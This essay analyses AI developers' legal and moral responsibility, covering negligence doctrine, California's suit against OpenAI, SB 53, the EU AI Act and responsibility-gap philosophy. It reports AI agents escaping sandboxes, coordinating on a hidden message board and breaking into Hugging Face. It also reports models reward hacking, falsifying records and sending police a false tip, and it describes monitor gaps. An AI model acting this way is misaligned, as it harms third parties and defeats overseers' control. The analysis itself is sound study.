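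Licences can also protect the people who already hold them from competition. Nearly a third of American workers need one, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that doctors have used their boards to keep competitors out, and that underfunded boards let bad doctors carry on. She would appoint as many non-practising members as practising engineers to the board, and give enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission. These are sensible precautions, though they would need money and attention for decades. Boards would also need a way to handle engineering work that AI systems do themselves. They cannot suspend a model's licence, so they would have to discipline whoever approved its work.

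### Negligence without a settled practice

Courts can enforce a standard of care even if no licence exists. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

The American judge Learned Hand put the question of breach into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose from its pier. A defendant is negligent if

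B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Take an invented example. A developer could isolate its test computers from the internet for $2 million. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance of a break-in that would do $100 million of damage. P × L is then $5 million, so leaving the computers connected is negligent. But suppose the developer can only say that the chance lies somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. P × L could then be anything from $100,000 to $10 million, and the formula gives no answer. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have known more.

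English law adopted a different test of breach for doctors. In 1954 John Bolam received electric shocks for depression at Friern Hospital in London. The staff gave him no drug to relax his muscles and did not hold him down, and the convulsions broke both his hip sockets. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the jury found against Bolam after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that a court may reject the experts' opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis.

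The *Bolam* test depends on a profession with many independent practitioners. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and most of the people qualified to testify about their methods work for one of them or used to. If three of five companies tested hacking agents on isolated computers and two did not, the two might count as a responsible body of opinion, and each could cite the other in its defence. If each of the five did something different, there would be no accepted practice to follow, and a judge would have to decide what was reasonable. The test is most lenient where a few companies share an unsafe practice. The *Bolitho* exception helps only if a judge can follow the reasoning behind the practice well enough to find its flaw.

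American courts defer to custom in this way mainly for recognised professions. In 1992 a federal court in New Jersey refused to treat computer consultants as professionals who could commit malpractice, because no licence or binding code of ethics held them to a higher standard. Consultants remain subject to ordinary negligence law, which treats custom only as evidence of reasonable care. In the classic case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges of coal in a storm. Like most tugs, they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

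Sharma's licence would therefore let victims sue for malpractice, but it would also give engineers who followed the profession's standards a strong defence, and a jury could not overrule the experts. Sharma counts this as an advantage, since it would protect careful engineers from juries that don't understand the work. This trade is reasonable in medicine, where standards rest on a long record of what happened to patients. In a field as young as AI, the public might give up the protection of *The T. J. Hooper* in return for whatever standards the companies' engineers had managed to agree on. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, who would treat ordinary software developers as professionals, doubts that AI engineers are ready for that status, for much the same reason.

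Another difficulty is deciding who is owed the duty. Mittelstadt objected that AI developers have no equivalent of a doctor's patient. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes the user. People who rely on an AI assistant for months come to trust it because of how it behaves towards them, but they cannot check how its developer trains or changes it. Lange argues that the developer has therefore taken on the duties of a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interest. These duties are loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and a developer could breach them without harming anyone, for example by training an assistant to keep people talking for the company's benefit. The argument is persuasive for AI companions and advisers, but it does not cover a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks.

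Strict liability would avoid arguments about care, because the defendant pays or is punished however careful it was. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. The European Union has adopted a milder, civil version in a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software and AI systems as products, and it makes the maker of a defective product pay for injuries without proof of negligence. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of models that no one fully understands may use that defence often.

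### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws rather than on negligence. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other prohibits public nuisances, which are conditions that interfere with the rights of the community as a whole. The state's claims about OpenAI's conduct are so far only allegations.

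OpenAI had no special relationship with Hugging Face, but courts often recognise a duty between strangers if one creates a foreseeable danger. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it knew that its models could behave destructively when pursuing a task.

Most of the complaint concerns breach of duty. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, put them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

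OpenAI's reply to the suit concerns industry custom. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that a spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since and to the safeguards it has strengthened. Evidence that other companies ran such tests in the same way would help OpenAI under the Bolam test, but much less under *The T. J. Hooper*. But if every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI can hardly say that it was unforeseeable.

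Causation looks fairly simple to show, since the attack would not have happened without the tests. OpenAI could argue that no one could have predicted the agents' route, which relied on stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not each detail, and a model able to find unknown flaws can be expected to find some.

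A negligence claim by the public would fail for lack of damage. Hugging Face could add up what the attack cost it, but most Californians have so far only been exposed to a risk, and negligence law does not compensate people for a risk that never becomes an injury. It also does not usually cover purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, the state's supreme court ruled that local businesses could not recover the income they had lost. A company that now spends more on security because of OpenAI's tests probably could not recover that money either. Public nuisance law, however, lets the state ask a judge to remove a danger before it injures anyone, and Bonta wants an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

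In 2017 a California appeals court held three manufacturers liable for nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Knowledge may matter in this case too, which is presumably why the state quotes OpenAI's own warnings and says the company acted "knowingly".

The claim about unfair business practices depends more on what OpenAI told people. The company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, which the state says was misleading. If the court agrees, it could rule against OpenAI without deciding how well a developer should understand or control its models. Other companies might then improve their oversight or just promise less. In its press release about the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office puts the broader complaint in terms Bridgman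 might have accepted: the public should not have to pay for protection from a company's "unsafe experiments".

### What the statutes require

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must normally report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Loss of control counts as a serious incident only if it kills or injures someone, but another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its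 controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company writes those promises itself. Anthropic's policy does not specify any finding that would require it to recall a model, so SB 53 does not require it to recall one either, and a vaguer policy would leave it with even fewer duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the heaviest duties.

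New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

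The European Union's AI Act requires more. Developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must normally test them, assess and reduce any risks to society at large, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. A regulator reviews their reasoning, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to the company.

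President Trump and the leading companies chose a voluntary approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

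| Rule | Legal force | Understanding | Control | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Binding | Not required | What the company's own framework promises | To the public and the state |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Not required | What the company's own framework promises | To the public and the state |
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code optional | Tests and risk assessment | Developers must reduce serious risks | Mainly to regulators |
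| White House Accord | Voluntary | No known requirement | Internal controls | To outside auditors |

None of these rules obliges a developer to explain why a frontier model behaves as it does. The EU makes developers document how they trained a model, but that doesn't explain its behaviour. Its separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which it is phasing in later, come a little closer, because the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do. Legislators had good reason not to demand a full explanation, since that would ban every frontier model, but less reason to leave so much of the control to documents that companies write for themselves.

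The White House Accord could fill part of that gap if its auditors have definite standards to check against. According to Reuters, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

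## Does not knowing excuse the maker?

The European Union's new liability rules usually excuse makers for defects that nobody could have discovered. Many people think about blame the same way, because it seems unfair to blame someone for what they could not have known. If they are right, developers who cannot explain or predict what their models do have an excuse for much of it, and the excuse gets stronger the less they understand.

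### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, makes the best-known argument of this kind, starting with ordinary machines. A manual tells people what a machine will do, and anyone who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. People know what a candle will do even without a written manual, so you are to blame if you burn your house down with one. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects candles to do that.

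No one can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible. But it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. The argument goes roughly like this:

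1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody else can either, including the people who operate it.
4. Therefore learning machines will cause some harm for which no one is to blame.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and unjust to blame people for them anyway, so he wanted a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility, both morally and legally.

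His best examples are machines that keep learning while people use them. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release, so they can at least test the same model customers will get. They still cannot read what the weights contain, which was his complaint about neural networks in general.

In a footnote, Matthias conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he called this "a different point". This concession seriously weakens his argument, because a company can decide whether a lift is fit to sell without predicting any particular wait.

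### Four ways to reply

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argued that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does unjustified harm, even though the weapon acts without a human in the loop. The same reasoning applies to civilian developers, who decide whether a model runs and with what permissions. Someone who lets a large dog off its lead in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but can prevent every bite by holding on to the lead. This is a good reply to developers who say they lacked control, if they had reason to expect trouble. But control alone is not enough for blame. A farmer decides whether to take the tractor out, and nobody blames him if a hidden flaw in the steering sends it through a neighbour's wall.

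In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that responsibility depends on a single test of knowledge and control. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, which are flexible enough to cover new technology. They can demand reasons, criticise or impose penalties, and they may direct some of these responses at a machine by correcting it. Tigard's argument supports the view that a company can owe an explanation even if no one there deserves blame. But it does less to close the gap in blame, since correcting a model does little for someone who wants to know whose fault an injury was.

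Peter Königs argued in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that believers in such gaps have not made clear when one occurs or shown why it would be so bad. Harm without a culprit is not new. Matthias himself described a technician on Earth who loses a vehicle on Mars in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. The comparison is weaker when a company earns money from a machine and strangers bear the losses.

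Maximilian Kiener accepts for the sake of argument that sometimes no one is to blame for what an AI system does, but he argues in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) that people can still take responsibility. He thinks they can make themselves answerable for what a system did by declaring that they are, even afterwards, much as people give permission by consenting. Bernard Williams earlier described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell him it was not his fault, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A company whose system causes harm through no fault of the company's can likewise explain what happened and help the victim without admitting fault. But a promise to "take full responsibility" places no burden on the company unless outsiders can question it and check its answers.

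### Ignorance that does not excuse

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the danger because he has not read a recent article about it in his medical journal. He does what he thinks best when he treats the baby, but he made a mistake earlier by not reading the journal.

Smith called the earlier failure a benighting act, one that leaves a person ignorant when they later do harm. On her account, the person is to blame for that act. People can fail to investigate, prevent themselves from finding out later, or draw a careless conclusion from evidence they already have. A developer might skip a test, switch off the logs, or treat a hundred clean trials as proof of safety. Ignorance that resulted from any of these acts would not be an excuse.

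If blame attaches only to the benighting act, luck matters less than people tend to think. Two doctors who don't read the same article are equally to blame for not reading it, even if only one ever treats such a baby. Many people would still judge a doctor more harshly for having harmed a child, and courts usually punish completed harm more severely.

Smith's account works well for things a developer could have found out, but it doesn't settle whether ignorance is an excuse when nobody yet knows the answer. The doctor could have read the article, but no article fully explains how a frontier model works.

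### Rosen's challenge

Gideon Rosen, a philosopher at Princeton University, used a similar idea in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) to argue that we can hardly ever be sure that anyone is to blame. Suppose a manager approves a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous. On Rosen's view, she is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing. Perhaps she skipped a test. But if she skipped it because she sincerely thought it unnecessary, she is to blame for skipping it only if she is to blame for thinking so, and we have to look further back for another failing.

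The search ends only when we find someone who acted while believing that, all things considered, they should not. Rosen thought that outsiders can rarely identify such moments, and that people can't reliably identify them even in themselves. People who give in to temptation have often first convinced themselves that it is all right.

William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that the search can stop sooner. He argued that people are to blame for their ignorance, even if they didn't know they were doing wrong, when others could reasonably have expected them to avoid it and they failed to because of faults such as laziness or arrogance. His reply is more convincing than Rosen's conclusion, which makes a manager who never thinks about safety harder to blame than one who worries about it and gives way under pressure. Rosen's challenge is still a good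 reason for caution about blaming individuals, because outsiders seldom know what an engineer believed at the time.

### Admitting that you do not understand

The doctor did not know that he was missing something. Frontier developers do know, and Anthropic, for one, admits it openly.

Suppose a car's brakes fail and the car hits a cyclist. If a garage checked the brakes last week and missed a hidden crack, the driver's ignorance is innocent. If she has not had the car serviced for five years and never thought about it, she is negligent, because she should have known. If she heard the brakes grinding and drove on because she was late, she knowingly took a risk, which most people think is worse. Criminal law calls this recklessness when the risk is serious and unjustified.

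A developer who admits that it does not understand its model cannot excuse itself by claiming it didn't know about the general danger, even if it could not have foreseen a particular failure. If it expects its agents to do something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, then over a million tasks it should expect about 100 harmful actions and can be practically certain of at least one. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee against a particular error. He was right that they don't, but blame doesn't require knowledge of the particular error. A factory owner who poisons a river can know that people downstream will fall ill without knowing who.

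The admission does not prove recklessness either. Surgeons knew they didn't understand ether, and they were right to use it. Taking a known risk is wrong only if the benefits don't justify it or an easy precaution would have reduced it. If Rosen is right, even a developer who gets this wrong is blameless, provided it sincerely believes release is for the best. Employees who think a release is wrong and help with it anyway would have the least excuse.

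Blaming developers for what they admit could lead them to keep quiet or to avoid investigating how their models fail. Smith's idea partly answers this worry, because a company that avoids finding out is to blame for its ignorance. A company that investigates and publishes the results deserves credit for that, but it still has to justify what it does next.

### Therac-25 and the four barriers

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) was far too confident in the Therac-25, a machine it built to treat cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result.

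The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or make X-rays by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the target was not in place, the strong beam hit the patient directly. An earlier model had separate hardware to prevent this, but AECL relied on software alone in the Therac-25. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed part of the change, so the machine fired the strong beam without the target and displayed only "Malfunction 54".

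Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reports that AECL's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no clear justification. After some of the early accidents, the company told hospitals that its machine could not have caused the injuries.

Helen Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25 in a 1996 essay, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that no one seems to have caused its failure. The second is the habit of treating bugs as a fact of nature. The third is the tendency to blame the computer, because it is the nearest cause of the harm and does work that a person used to be responsible for. The fourth is that software companies claim the rights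 of ownership but refuse liability for their products.

It is fair to blame AECL despite these barriers, because it could have kept the separate hardware, tested the software properly and taken the first reports seriously. Nissenbaum wanted people to presume that someone is accountable for a malfunction unless a careful inquiry shows that nobody was to blame. This is a better starting point than Matthias's, because a company that expects an inquiry has a reason to keep records and find faults early.

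Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the barriers 26 years later in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022). They found all four still in place and argued that machine learning had made bugs a better excuse. In 1996, calling an error inevitable was often a way to avoid blame. A statistical model really will make some errors, and experts may regard these as part of how it works. The paper's example is a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If 10,000 people use it, about 600 get a wrong answer, and the developer can describe all of those errors as expected. But someone decided that 94% was good enough, and that person can explain why. If the system does worse than promised, the developer can call the shortfall a bug, although the real cause may be careless testing.

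Cooper and colleagues also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", because an algorithm can't answer for anything. Nissenbaum had compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The 2022 paper adds the political scientist Mark Bovens's questions about who must answer, for what, to whom, and in which circumstances. These questions help with machines that learn, because we can often say who owes an explanation before we know who was at fault. Cooper and colleagues also think people can solve the technical problem of tracing harm through models that developers build from other people's components. That is more plausible for finding out who chose the training data than why a model produced a particular sentence.

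### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a police site that collects information about killings. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page gave no description of a killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A filter marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

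No one at Anthropic could have foreseen those words or that murder, but it was much easier to foresee that the model might send someone a false message. Many web pages contain forms, and real people read what is submitted through them. Anthropic had evidently thought about the dangers of a live website, because it told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but it did not rule out submitting forms.

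There had been earlier warnings too. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one of them in May. It is unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed that one by July. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* describes how models in Anthropic's own research had tried to contact the police when users asked for something that might be illegal. That is a weaker warning because it concerns a different kind of behaviour.

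Several people could have prevented the tip. Whoever wrote the instructions could have added a line about forms. Whoever set up the test could have used saved copies of web pages or blocked outgoing submissions, which would have worked whatever the model did. A manager could have insisted on either. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, relays the company's view that clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but that vague tasks also come up every day in real use. That is a good reason to use technical barriers as well as better instructions. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it could have done this before July.

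Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The company did not know about the tip for those 72 days because it had not yet checked the records of that test. It had been reviewing old records since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Looking for break-ins first made sense, but a company that lets a model act on live websites and leaves the records unread for ten weeks is partly to blame for not knowing what they contain.

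Ignorance cannot excuse the other nine days. Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip, and says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. But the police did not need a finished review to look for the tip, and they found it after meeting with the company on 8 October. The delay did no known harm, but only because the spam filter had worked, which Anthropic presumably couldn't know until it asked.

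The theories disagree about this case less than one might expect. Matthias was writing about machines that people could not supervise and society could not do without. No one could have predicted the tip, which makes it look like a responsibility gap at first, but Anthropic could have supervised this test or gone without it. Himmelreich's reply fits better, because the people who connected the model to live websites controlled whether it could send anything. If Tigard is right, the police can demand an explanation even if no one was at fault. Anthropic belatedly gave one in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which is close to what Kiener means by taking responsibility.

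On Smith's account, Anthropic is to blame for the choices that kept it from knowing, such as testing on live websites without promptly checking the records. The blame would be the same if the model had never reached the police site. Rosen would look for someone who believed the test was wrong and ran it anyway, and the public record does not show that anyone did. He might excuse even the nine-day wait if the staff sincerely thought they should finish their review first.

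Nissenbaum's barriers help explain why Anthropic's own account is not enough. The company attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, but in Philadelphia no restriction blocked it. Even where the label fits, it can have the same effect as "bug" did in 1996, because it describes a fault in the model and leaves out the people who gave the model access to a live website.

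The present evidence suggests that Anthropic was mildly negligent. It was at fault for not knowing the danger, because an obvious and easy precaution would have prevented the tip, but there is no evidence that anyone saw the danger and ignored it. If Anthropic ran the same test again without that precaution, it would be knowingly taking the risk.

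## How well developers understand and control today's systems

Anthropic could have foreseen the false police tip fairly easily. It is usually harder to say what a developer could have known or prevented, and each of the four views makes an assumption about this. People who would withhold opaque systems assume developers understand very little about them. Defenders of testing assume monitoring catches what the tests miss. Careful developers assume they can control their models better than their rivals would. Those who want licences and laws assume there is good practice to enforce.

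### What Amodei admitted in 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei conceded that outsiders are right to be alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own models. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He hoped for a kind of brain scan for AI that would reveal, for example, a tendency to deceive. He bet that researchers would have a reliable one within five to ten years, possibly years after the powerful systems arrived, although Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in a model by 2027.

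### How researchers find concepts inside a model

A neuron in a neural network is one of the many values the network computes on the way to its output. Early researchers found neurons in image models with obvious meanings, such as one that detected cars by combining signals from others that detected wheels. Neurons in language models were more confusing. One in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text, among other things.

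The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Here is an invented example with two neurons and three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 1 | 0 |
| Legal citation | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Insult | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Telling a citation from an insult requires the values of both neurons, because neuron A is at −0.5 for either one. This arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. In a text with both a citation and an insult, the values would add up to −1 for neuron A and 0 for the other neuron, which matches none of the three concepts.

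Researchers can try to recover such patterns with a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the neurons' values at one point in the network. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with the open model Llama 3 8B, and got the most useful results from a collection of chat conversations.
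2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each x from a few patterns out of a very long list. It first computes how strongly each pattern is present, f = max(0, Wx + b), and then adds the patterns up again, x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this sum small:

   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Researchers train an autoencoder to copy a model's internal activity, penalizing it for poor copies and for using many patterns at once. They choose a weight, λ, to balance the two penalties. Each resulting pattern is called a feature. Another AI model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a short label for it, such as "hedging or hesitating". The label only shows which texts the feature goes with, so researchers also turn the feature up or down to test whether it affects the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought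 up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers also trace how features trigger one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of them. The autoencoder also copies the model's activity imperfectly, and whatever it leaves out stays unexplained. When researchers tried the method on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the features often got about the same scores on the usual quality measures as those from a trained model. Tracing is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to work out what the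 model did with a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Why knowing the parts need not predict the behaviour

Even if researchers had a correct label for every feature in a model, they could not predict its behavior from the labels alone. The output depends on how the features act together, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs.

Agents are even harder to predict, because each action changes what the model reads next. If researchers could predict each step with 99.9% accuracy, and their errors were independent, they would have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of predicting every step of a 1,000-step task correctly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July often left records millions of tokens long. Much of what they read came from other agents, so nobody could have predicted that input by studying the model alone.

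Interpretability has been more successful at diagnosis. In one exercise Amodei describes, a team trained a flaw into a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise was a fair test of the tools, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Real incidents have been harder to explain. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests, after someone mistakenly left an outside test environment connected to the internet. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company still could not say how far the models had realised the internet was real. In September its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and reran the model from there. Anthropic reported that Claude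 Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. The company learned this from the model's behaviour, after the original incident.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers have learned more about which kinds of training make a model misbehave. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often determines whether the model gets a reward. An answer that passes the grader usually satisfies the user too, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model has learned to pass the grader or to satisfy the user.

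In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which tests whether a model acts to get reward or to do what its users and developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it favoured. In a hypothetical case, a model might be taught that its grader rewards long answers while its users want short ones. Versions from later in the run more often favoured the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

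Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much, and neither did the same model before this training. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause wider misbehaviour. But Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

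A developer that knows flawed training tasks can do this has a duty to find and repair them, and it is able to do so. Anthropic tried in April, when it froze its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Before the freeze, its engineers had been producing environments faster than they could check them. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Developers could notice all of these problems without understanding the network's internal workings.

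### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was allowed to use one specified flaw to attack a target program inside a sandbox. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. It had also reduced its usual safeguards, as testers often do.

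By 13 July about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and around 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code collections.

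Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents did not stop when they got stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and expected a grader to check how they got it, so they looked for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

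Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model behaved similarly in simulations based partly on this incident, but that does not prove the cause was the same. OpenAI found that training had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. METR's investigators did not examine the training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

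The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO", then carried on as if it had received permission.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. They had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 records, many of them enormous, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and although they noticed no lies in its analysis, they could not rule them out. In at least 7% of the records, agents had falsified entries as an experiment. The broad account is still reliable because OpenAI's own investigation agrees with most of it.

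### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a detailed timeline. Set beside what the company's staff knew at each point, the main events were these:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents during training | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, a team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
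| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | The tests restarted |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
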